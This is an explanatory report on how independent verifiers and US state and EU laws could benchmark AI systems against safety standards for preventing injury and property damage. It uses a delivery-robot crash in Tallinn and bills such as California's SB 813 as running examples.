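# Standards for preventing injury and property damage from AI systems: which frameworks can serve as benchmarks for verification

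## What is being verified, and what kinds of standard exist

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what a product, or the organization behind it, should do to prevent injury and property damage. Engineers have long written such standards for machines, cars and medical devices. Artificial intelligence (AI) now runs parts of many of those products, and it also does things that machinery standards were not designed to cover, such as answering a question about a drug dose. Newer standards and frameworks deal specifically with AI. Legislators in several US states have considered licensing or designating outside bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to confirm that AI systems follow best practice for preventing injury and property damage.

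An IVO needs a benchmark, meaning a standard or framework to check the system against. California's bill SB 813 did not supply one. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysed the March 2025 version of the bill, under which the state attorney general would have judged applicants partly on "the adequacy of the applicant's plan to develop measurable standards". Applicants would therefore have had to supply their own benchmark. Many standards and frameworks could serve as one, but some cover the machine, others the company's records, and others the way to run a test. A verifier who picks the wrong one can issue a truthful certificate that has little to do with whether anyone gets hurt.

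### How an AI system comes to injure someone

AI systems can cause physical harm in roughly five ways, the most obvious being by moving a machine. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, rolled onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Wilkins (2026) changed this to "at least nine" when retelling the incident in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. The operator, Starship Technologies, blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

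The injured passengers were inside the bus, and the robot touched none of them, so a verifier would have learned nothing about this accident by measuring how hard the robot bumps into a person's shin. That measurement might still matter in other cases. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman in Tempe, Arizona, has sued the same company, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in 2023 while she was working in a university parking garage. So even a small, slow machine needs at least two kinds of evidence, one about direct contact with people and one about accidents in which it doesn't touch the people who are hurt.

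Software can also do damage through the equipment and infrastructure it controls, such as a boiler, a water pump or part of a power grid, even when no robot is involved. One failure can set off others, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of such cascading failures where people rely on AI in critical infrastructure or emergency response without enough human oversight.

In medical decisions, a clinician usually stands between the software and the patient. If a program that reads scans misses a bleed, the patient is harmed because the doctor delays treatment. Advice to a user also causes harm when someone acts on it, but without a clinician in between, as when a chatbot gives a wrong dose and the user takes it.

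Misuse by a third party differs from the other risks because the system may work exactly as its user wishes, such as by giving competent help to someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers or make a poison. SB 813 would have required each applicant to explain its approach to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as to more ordinary accidents.

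These routes differ in how easily a verifier can draw a boundary around the system. For a delivery robot, the verifier can list the operating conditions that the verification covers: places, speeds, weather, users and tasks. For a general chatbot, the operating conditions are more or less whatever anyone types and whatever they then do with the answer, which is much of the reason it is difficult to find a benchmark for chatbots.

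### Hazard, harm, risk and acceptable risk

Most safety standards share a vocabulary that comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued it as instructions for the committees that write standards. It is still in use, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for settings where people and machines share the work of maintaining safety.

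In Guide 51, harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. (SB 813 covered only personal injury and property damage, and from here on "harm" means only those.) A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a moving robot is a hazard even if it never hurts anyone. Risk is the probability that harm occurs, combined with how severe the harm would be. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once a hazardous event occurs.

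A verifier has to know whether a promised limit applies per crossing or per city per year. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 robots that each make 20 signal-controlled crossings a day, or 20,000 in total. If a robot enters on red once in a million crossings, this happens somewhere in the city every 50 days. If one in a hundred of these events forces a vehicle to brake hard enough to injure somebody, an injury occurs about once in 14 years. With ten times as many robots, an injury occurs about every 16 months, even though the risk per crossing is the same.

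Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a law, standard or organization allows in a given setting. ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses the term "tolerable risk" and treats the two as synonyms. Its definition ties the level to "the current values of society", and setting the level also involves considering what is technically achievable and cost-effective, but the guide gives no number. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not acceptable, so nobody can verify that a system is safe until somebody has decided how much risk to accept. The guide advises against using "safe" as a label because buyers tend to read it as a promise of no risk.

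Guide 51 also requires standards writers to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. This clearly includes a child climbing on a robot, and probably includes a worried parent asking a general chatbot about a dose. It is less clear whether it includes a determined attacker.

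The guide also sets an order for reducing risk: designing the hazard out, then adding guards and protective devices, and only then relying on information for the user. After the Tallinn crash, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This comes close to designing the hazard out, because a robot that never uses a crossing cannot misread its signal. A warning label on the robot, which belongs to the last step, would not have protected the people on the bus.

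Finally, a record of few or no past accidents is weak evidence of low risk. Companies with new products are likely to offer such a record.

### Four kinds of document

For verification, it is better to separate risk guidance, management-system standards, product and functional-safety standards, and test methods, even though people tend to call them all "standards". The Tallinn robot would be assessed differently under each.

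Risk guidance helps an organization think about what could go wrong. Examples include ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management for AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A verifier working from guidance would read the operator's risk assessment and check, for instance, whether it mentions that the robot might misread a signal at night, and whether it covers people inside vehicles as well as pedestrians. These checks are useful, but guidance generally has no pass mark, so two competent verifiers could read the same assessment and disagree about whether it was good enough.

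A management-system standard covers how an organization runs its processes. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The verifier would look at the company, checking who is responsible for safety, whether staff investigate incidents, and whether they act on what they find. In the Tallinn case, the city's transport company alleged that the robot left the scene, while Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. An auditor would want to see how Starship keeps and reviews such logs.

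*Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2024), the June 2024 draft of an international guide to certification schemes for AI, records a serious objection, raised during drafting, to relying on a management system alone. The objection is that an organization with such a system defines its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and so may fall short of what others would accept. For example, a company could keep perfect records about a robot that runs red lights. The objection seems right for physical harm, although good processes do make it more likely that someone notices such failures.

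Product and functional-safety standards apply to the product itself. ISO 12100 covers machinery, ISO 14971 covers medical devices, and IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to a hazard. A safety function is an action that keeps a machine safe, and the relevant one for the robot is staying off the road while the signal is red. The verifier would ask how reliably the robot does that and what it does when its cameras cannot make out the signal.

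Within this family, ISO/IEC's guide distinguishes standards whose committee has already assessed the risks of a known product from standards that leave the assessment to the manufacturer, such as ISO 12100 and ISO 14971. With the first kind, the verifier can find requirements in the text and check them. The second kind is much harder to verify because the verifier must also judge whether the manufacturer found the right hazards and chose a defensible level of acceptable risk. This is the more likely situation for a new kind of AI product.

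A test method is a procedure for getting a result. ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, sets out how to use formal (mathematical) methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A simple method for the robot would specify a crossing after dark, a lit advertisement behind the signal, the robot's approach and a count of how often it waits. Two laboratories that followed it properly could get comparable results, but they would need a separate criterion to decide whether waiting 997 times out of 1,000 is good enough.

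Under Guide 51, a standard that prescribes performance should list the risks to control, state a clear performance requirement for each control measure, and give a detailed method for checking compliance. The guide's example is a braking system that must stop a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h within a stated number of metres. A tester can check this by measuring the stopping distance, but the instruction "brakes should be adequate" sets no distance to check against. A criterion is a requirement that evidence can show to be met or unmet, and most writing about AI risk does not yet take that form.

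### Who checks, and what they attest

Testing, inspecting, auditing and certifying against a standard are together called conformity assessment. The maker can do the assessment and issue a declaration. A customer can do it before buying, though the international vocabulary has no special term for the result. When an independent body does it and attests to the outcome, that is called certification. An IVO would normally be the independent body.

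Testing and auditing gather evidence, and certification is a formal statement based on that evidence. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. The table applies these activities to the robot. The standards in the right-hand column govern the people doing the checking and contain no requirements for robots. Most of them come from ISO/IEC's 2024 draft, but the accreditation standard comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

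| Activity | What it would mean for the delivery robot | Standard for those who do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running the robot at a crossing and recording whether it waits | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examining a robot and judging it against stated requirements | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Management-system auditing | Reading records and interviewing staff to see whether the company follows its processes | ISO 19011 |
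| Management-system certification | Attesting that the company's management system meets a standard | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Product certification | Attesting that the robot itself meets stated requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Accreditation | Attesting that the laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The two certification rows, for products and for management systems, need to be distinguished because a company can advertise either as "certified". For third-party assessment of high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, CEN and CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065, the product route, as the preferred standard. Some of the ISO/IEC drafters wanted to certify both the AI system as a product and the organization's management of it, under the label "joint certification". Others replied that many product schemes already include some review of the management system,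 and that a new label would confuse the market. Product certification is more relevant to preventing injury, but it requires product requirements to certify against, which many AI systems lack.

A certificate can also come from a certifier that is not accredited. Under the 2024 draft, a certifier could demonstrate its competence through accreditation, membership of a peer-assessment group, or its own declaration that it meets the relevant standard. A state that licenses an IVO judges the IVO's competence itself, and could require accreditation as part of that judgement. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology* (2025), already sets requirements specifically for certifiers of AI management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria.

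### The unfinished guide to AI certification schemes

ISO/IEC 42007, the guide to certification schemes for AI systems themselves, is at an earlier stage of development. A scheme is the set of rules that define what is assessed, against which requirements and by what method. An IVO that draws up its own plan for certifying AI systems is in effect writing a scheme.

Under the 2024 draft, the scheme's owner identifies the system, its intended use, the life-cycle stages the assessment covers and the properties to assess, then selects requirements, activities and qualified people. The certificate can state the exact system, the dated requirements it met, its intended uses and users, the uses it is not meant for, and an expiry date. A certificate for the Tallinn robot could therefore be much more informative than "certified safe" by specifying a software version and excluding night-time operation.

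That draft listed 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including safety, but left blank every cell of a table meant to match each property with controls, assessment methods and reference standards. It sensibly proposed that a property would probably be dropped if nobody could turn it into assessable requirements. It also left open when a patch or update should trigger a new assessment, and its note on that question begins, "Not sure how to tackle this."

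ISO/IEC opened the ballot on 42007 in July 2024, registered the project that November, and circulated a committee draft for study and ballot on 20 November 2025. By August 2026 it had become a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote on a nearly finished text. Germany's standards institute, which lists it as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), took public comments until 3 November 2026. An IVO can therefore borrow from the draft but cannot yet cite it as a published standard. Its stated scope is a framework and guidance for developing and operating schemes, so even after publication, the IVO would still have to find or write specific requirements, such as how reliably a robot must stop at a red light.

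## What the law asks of a benchmark

How strict a benchmark must be depends mostly on what a company gets for meeting it. A weak benchmark misleads some buyers if the reward is a label for the company's website, but if the reward is protection from lawsuits, people the system injures may go without compensation because the benchmark's writers overlooked a risk. A state or an IVO therefore needs to settle the legal effect of passing before it chooses a benchmark.

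### Four legal effects

Suppose a delivery robot certified by an IVO knocks somebody down, and that person (the plaintiff) sues the operator. Ordinarily, the plaintiff must show that the operator's carelessness or a defect in the robot more likely than not caused the injury. The certificate could change the case a little or a lot.

The certificate's weakest legal effect is to serve as evidence that the operator took care. The operator can show it to the jury, the plaintiff's expert can respond, for example by pointing out that all the tests took place in daylight, and the jury decides whether the operator was careful enough.

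A rebuttable presumption goes further, because the court assumes the operator is not liable unless the plaintiff rebuts that assumption. Its effect depends on what the plaintiff must show. Some presumptions end as soon as the plaintiff produces contrary evidence. These change very little, because plaintiffs have to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. Others hold until the plaintiff meets a higher standard of proof than usual, which many injured people could not do.

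An affirmative defense defeats the claim even if the plaintiff proves carelessness. The operator only has to prove that it held a valid certificate at the time. A safe harbor is a rule that protects companies for following a named standard, and the term covers both presumptions and affirmative defenses.

Finally, a government can prohibit the sale of the robot unless it meets the benchmark. This is the strongest effect in that no company can opt out. But a company that meets the benchmark may still be held liable in a lawsuit if the robot hurts someone.

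When a certificate is only evidence, a court can correct for a poor benchmark case by case. A safe harbor removes some or all of that correction, so the benchmark itself must state which risks it covers, what the pass mark is and which version of the system passed.

### How courts already treat custom and standards

Without a new statute, American courts generally treat compliance with a standard only as evidence of reasonable care. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Following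 common practice therefore helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee that it wins. This matters for AI, where best practice is only a few years old and the companies being assessed have written much of it.

The usual reference for product regulations is section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it to summarize the case law, and it binds a state's courts only where they adopt it. Under section 4, a product that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that rule addresses. A product that complies can still be defective, although the court should consider its compliance.

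The institute's commentary also gives compliance unusual weight when the rule is recent, addresses the specific design feature in dispute, and came from a thorough, expert process. These are sensible criteria for an AI benchmark too. General risk frameworks do badly on the second, because they don't address any particular design feature.

Section 4 covers statutes and regulations, so it applies to a voluntary standard, such as one from ISO, only if a government adopts the standard. Courts usually admit voluntary standards as evidence in negligence cases, which depend on how careful the defendant was. They are less consistent about admitting them in strict-liability cases, which depend on whether the product was defective, regardless of how careful its maker was. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for some purposes and not others. In *Sullivan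 v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a scaffold maker tell the jury that its product met industry standards. A robot company's certificate could therefore help it defend against an injured person's negligence claim but be excluded as evidence on the strict-liability claim.

### California's SB 813, from shield to evidence

California's SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally tried to replace this default with something much stronger. Under the March 2025 version, private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified that developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practice for preventing personal injury and property damage. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these certifiers. If a system was certified when it injured someone, the certificate would have been an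 affirmative defense against every claim except intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the problem with the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also thought the defense would give companies using a certified system a reason not to look for dangers in it, since knowing about them might later help to prove intent. Certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards, and the attorney general would have had no power to modify their plans. The argument that companies would avoid looking for dangers is the hardest to answer, because it would apply even if the benchmark were good.

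Business groups objected to the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it lacked objective criteria, and asked what would count as "significant harm", "heightened care" or "acceptable mitigation of risk". TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on the work of ISO and the American National Standards Institute instead of setting up new organizations. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that a shield was unnecessary because, if the certifiers' standards were good, a company could already tell a court that it had followed them.

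McNerney replied that independent experts could adapt standards to a changing technology without imposing excessive bureaucracy on developers. A group of academics and civil-society experts added that AI moves too fast for traditional agencies, and that the certifiers would remain accountable to government. These are decent reasons for letting outside experts write the standards, but much weaker reasons for letting compliance with them defeat an injured person's claim. McNerney agreed to drop the affirmative defense, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer, though not other companies using the system, had taken due care replaced it. This gave developers far less protection, because admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would have overcome it.

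By June 2026 the bill had changed again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would have published two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, transport, cybersecurity and everything else the standards would cover. TechNet warned that states could end up with conflicting definitions of best practice. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued in the bill's favor that a standing body could keep standards current, whereas technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before anyone implemented them. In July, committee amendments added the sentence about lawsuits that is still in the law.

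Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and the two tiers. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can apply to become an IVO. Applicants must still submit their own proposed "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies". The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI engineers and safety experts.

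No company has to hire an IVO, and failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate but may not make its fee depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass every company, although an IVO might still be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

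In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts would have treated such an audit in much the same way without this clause. The clause might matter in strict-liability cases, where a California judge could otherwise have kept some of this evidence from the jury.

The agency identifies existing standards, while each IVO proposes its own metrics, and it is unclear whether a metric invented by an IVO would count as an identified standard. Until the agency clarifies this, an IVO would be safer building on published documents. The clause also makes the audit relevant without reference to its result, so a plaintiff could presumably use a bad report as readily as a company could use a good one.

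The 2025 bill used the terms "personal injury" and "property damage" throughout, but the law contains neither. An IVO now needs expertise in "the risks posed by an AI system or model". The law also defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law, which seems closer to auditing a company than testing an AI system. A California IVO can still choose to concentrate on physical harm, but the law no longer requires it to.

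### Virginia's four-part test

Virginia's bill kept the focus on physical harm and was much more exact about what an IVO had to bring. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, an applicant would have named each risk that it proposed to verify and submitted four things for it:

1. a proposed definition of acceptable levels of risk;
2. measurable metrics;
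3. target levels for those metrics, with the data sources behind them and the methods of measurement;
4. a protocol for evaluating and reporting whether verified systems meet the metrics on an ongoing basis.

This four-part test is useful well beyond Virginia, because an IVO can use it to see which parts any standard or framework is missing. The table applies the test to the risk of a delivery robot entering a crossing on a red light. The figures are invented and are based on the earlier assumption that one in a hundred such entries injures somebody.

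| Part of the test | Possible entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | At most one injury per 100 million signal-controlled crossings, counting people in vehicles as well as pedestrians |
| Metric | Entries on red per million crossings |
| Target, data source and method | At most one per million, counted by matching the robots' logs with the city's signal records |
| Evaluation protocol | Monthly figures to the IVO, spot checks of the logs, and a new test after any change to the software that reads signals |

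The metric counts red-light entries because injuries are too rare to count within a reasonable time. It works only as long as one entry in a hundred leads to an injury. If the operator moved its robots to streets with faster traffic, they could still meet the target while injuring more people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that, for AI in general, it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. For a robot at a crossing, an IVO can at least identify where the metric might stop predicting injuries.

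The test sets no numerical thresholds. The applicant proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable, and the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which would have issued the licenses, decides whether every element of the plan is adequate. VITA could have licensed an IVO for only some of the risks in its application, so an IVO with a good plan for collisions and a vague one for hacking could have received a license for collisions only.

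The rule for revoking licenses conflicts with the idea of acceptable risk. VITA would have had to revoke an IVO's license if a verified system caused material harm of the type the IVO's limit was meant to prevent. But any limit above zero allows some harm. With the figures above and 20,000 crossings a day, a fleet that exactly met its target would still injure someone about once in 14 years, and the IVO would then face revocation even though the system had performed as promised. VITA could have let the IVO cure the problem first if the public interest required it, but it's hard to see what the IVO would cure. A better trigger would be a rate of harm above the approved limit.

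Virginia's legislators replaced the licensing scheme in SB 384 and its companion, HB 797, with an order for a study, which passed 84–14 in one chamber and 40–0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider the size and nature of the risks, whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics" for them, what standards exist for reducing them, how people evaluate whether those measures work, what other states do, and what a scheme would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also assess whether licensing is feasible and whether VITA or another agency could run it.

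The study therefore has to establish whether applicants could have passed the four-part test, which the original bill assumed. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026, and the state's register of legislative reports listed it as pending in August. Its findings on metrics and existing standards would be the first thing to check for anyone planning a scheme in Virginia. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reported that Delegate Cliff Hayes, who introduced HB 797, predicted Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. Hayes made the prediction as the legislature's audit commission issued recommendations of its own.

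### Ohio and Minnesota attach a shield

Two other bills, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), combine a test very similar to the four-part test with protection in court. Representative Mathews introduced the Ohio bill on 11 December 2025, and it had not advanced by 27 February 2026, according to the state Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026). Verification is voluntary for companies under both bills.

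| | Virginia SB 384, as introduced | Ohio HB 628 | Minnesota SF 4636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | VITA | Attorney general | Commissioner of commerce |
| What the metrics must show | Whether the acceptable level of risk "produces beneficial outcomes" | Whether the system attains acceptable risk mitigation, using "reasonable proxies" | Same as Virginia |
| What the IVO must set | Target levels | Baselines and target levels | Target levels |
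| Effect in an injury lawsuit | None stated | Presumption against liability | Presumption against liability |
| How a plaintiff overcomes it | Not applicable | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury | Not stated |

Ohio's wording of the test is better because an IVO needs to know whether a system has reached the acceptable level of risk, and Ohio's metrics measure that. Virginia's and Minnesota's wording concerns whether that level does any good, which is a harder question. The baseline is also an improvement, since a target of one red-light entry per million crossings means more if the reader knows that the robots' earlier rate was one per hundred thousand.

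Both bills create a "rebuttable presumption", but the protection it gives companies is very different. In Ohio, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", of one of six kinds of misconduct, such as recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a corrective action that the IVO had ordered. Ordinary negligence is not on the list, so a company that was merely negligent, and honest with its IVO, would win. This puts HB 628 close to the affirmative defense that California abandoned. One difference is that HB 628's duty to disclose new risks gives companies some reason to report the risks they find, though not much reason to look for them.

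Minnesota's bill has no standard for rebutting its presumption, so the courts would probably apply the state's general rule of evidence. Under that rule, a presumption requires the opposing party to produce evidence but does not change who must persuade the jury. An injured plaintiff already has to do both, so the presumption might give the defendant almost no extra protection.

Both presumptions apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. A certificate covering only "collisions with pedestrians" would not have protected the operator of the Tallinn robot against claims by the bus passengers, but one covering "injury arising from the robot's movement in traffic" probably would have. Companies would want the broader description, but an IVO should accept that description only if it has metrics and targets for everything covered.

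The benchmark can also change after licensing. In both states an IVO could revise its technical requirements as soon as it notified the regulator, who would then have six months to reject the revision. A court would need to know which version applied on the day of the injury.

### States that name a framework

A legislature can name a framework in the statute instead of letting IVOs propose benchmarks. Ohio did this for cybersecurity in 2018, giving companies an affirmative defense in data-breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conform to one of several listed frameworks, including NIST's. For AI, people usually cite Colorado, Texas and Montana, but none of these states gives a company that follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 a defense against an ordinary injury claim.

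Colorado's 2024 act came closest to a safe harbor, but it concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) describes an affirmative defense for companies that complied with a designated risk framework and also took steps to find and correct violations. The defense never came into use. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new law drops the requirement for risk programs aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). It also drops the affirmative defenses, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so older guides that list Colorado as rewarding NIST compliance are out of date. Draft rules published on 6 October 2026 keep the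 new law's start date of 1 January 2027. Later that month, the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) proposed that no obligations apply until at least twelve months after the state publishes the final rules.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. The protection applies when the state attorney general enforces the act, which mainly bans intentional misconduct such as building a system to incite self-harm. A person knocked over by a delivery robot would sue under ordinary Texas injury law, where the act provides no defense.

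Texas's older product liability statute is a better model for physical harm. It creates a rebuttable presumption in favor of a manufacturer whose design met a mandatory federal safety standard, if that standard governed the risk that caused the injury. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Ohio's HB 628 has a similar rule about withheld information but no rule about inadequate standards. Adding one would partly address the California committee's objections, because meeting a benchmark would no longer protect a company if a plaintiff showed that the benchmark was inadequate.

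Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 relates most directly to property and physical safety. A company that deploys an AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk-management policy, taking into account NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Complying gives the company no protection in court. A verifier could confirm that a water company has such a policy and took a framework into account, but this would not show how often the AI shuts the wrong valve.

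### The European Union's presumption of conformity

European Union (EU) legislation sets broad essential requirements that products must meet to be sold, and European standards bodies write detailed "harmonized" standards to go with them. Once the European Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may prove compliance another way, but most prefer the standard because they then don't have to make their own case that the product complies.

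Article 40 of the EU's AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in many regulated products (machinery also has its own regulation). The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so if a standard addresses accuracy but not resistance to tampering, the company must still show that its system resists tampering.

Progress on the AI standards has been slow. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. prEN 18286 was the first to reach public comment, at the end of October 2025. It covers the quality-management system that the AI Act requires of providers and sets no limit on injuries. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were not ready. A draft gives no presumption of conformity, so an American IVO that uses one gets its technical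 content without any legal standing.

The presumption also does not apply in the civil courts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If an injured person shows that a product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that met every requirement gets no matching presumption, because compliance is only one of the circumstances that the court weighs. Section 4 of the American restatement has much the same asymmetry.

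Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after sale from software updates they control, so a certificate for the original version may help little after an update. The robot in the Tallinn crash was on the streets before the December date, so any claim that it was defective falls under Estonia's older product-liability rules.

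## Verifying against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Colorado, Texas and Montana have named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in legislation, so it is likely to be the first benchmark an American IVO considers. Congress asked for the framework in 2020, and NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. It is voluntary and applies to any AI system in any industry. NIST wrote it to help organizations manage their own risks, so an IVO has to add a good deal to it before using it to pass or fail a system.

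### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions:

- **Govern** covers the organization as a whole, including who is responsible for risk, how staff are trained and how the company deals with suppliers.
- **Map** covers the setting of a particular system: its purpose, the people it might affect, and how likely and how severe each effect could be.
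- **Measure** covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
- **Manage** covers what the organization does about the risks it has found, such as deciding which to treat first, shutting down a system that misbehaves and responding to incidents.

The functions contain 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two. The outcome in Manage 2.4, for example, is having a way to deactivate a system that isn't working as intended.

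NIST says the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and it lets organizations select the subcategories they want. A company that claims to follow the framework might therefore be working on all 72 subcategories or only ten. An IVO has to list the subcategories it will check before it can verify the claim.

Two companion documents add detail. One, the online Playbook, suggests actions and questions for each subcategory. NIST says users can adopt as many or as few of these suggestions as they like, so skipping a suggestion isn't a failure.

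The other companion is a profile, NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, several of which could lead to physical harm. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and recommendations to self-harm. Another is "confabulation", in which a system confidently presents false content. In one of NIST's examples, a made-up summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

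The profile suggests actions for managing these risks, but NIST acknowledges that the risks are hard to estimate, partly because of the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". Parts of the profile are also out of date. Its discussion of biological weapons relies on studies in which language models available by July 2024 gave attackers little more help than a search engine. An IVO would need results for the model it is assessing.

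### The passages on physical safety

NIST takes its definition of safety from an ISO/IEC technical specification. An AI system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Read literally, this definition does not allow for acceptable risk, as Guide 51's does. No delivery robot could meet it, because crossing a road always puts somebody in a little danger. A verifier therefore has to rely on the framework's subcategories, especially Measure 2.6, which covers safety.

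The table breaks Measure 2.6 into its parts and adds the other subcategories that matter most for injury and property damage.

| Subcategory | Key words | Can a verifier check it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" | Yes, but any tolerance will do |
| Map 5.1 | "Likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" | Yes, for the impacts that the company identified |
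| Measure 2.3 | Performance shown in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | Partly, because "similar" is a matter of judgement |
| Measure 2.6 | "evaluated regularly for safety risks" | Yes, once somebody sets the interval |
| Measure 2.6 | "demonstrated to be safe" | No, not without a criterion for "safe" |
| Measure 2.6 | "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" | Only against the tolerance that the company set |
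| Measure 2.6 | "can fail safely" | Yes, once somebody defines a safe failure |
| Measure 2.6 | Metrics reflecting "response times for AI system failures" | Yes, but no response time is too slow |
| Manage 1.4 | Residual risks to "downstream acquirers" and "end users" are documented | Yes, but bystanders are missing |
| Manage 2.4 | Means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" the system | Yes, by asking for a demonstration |

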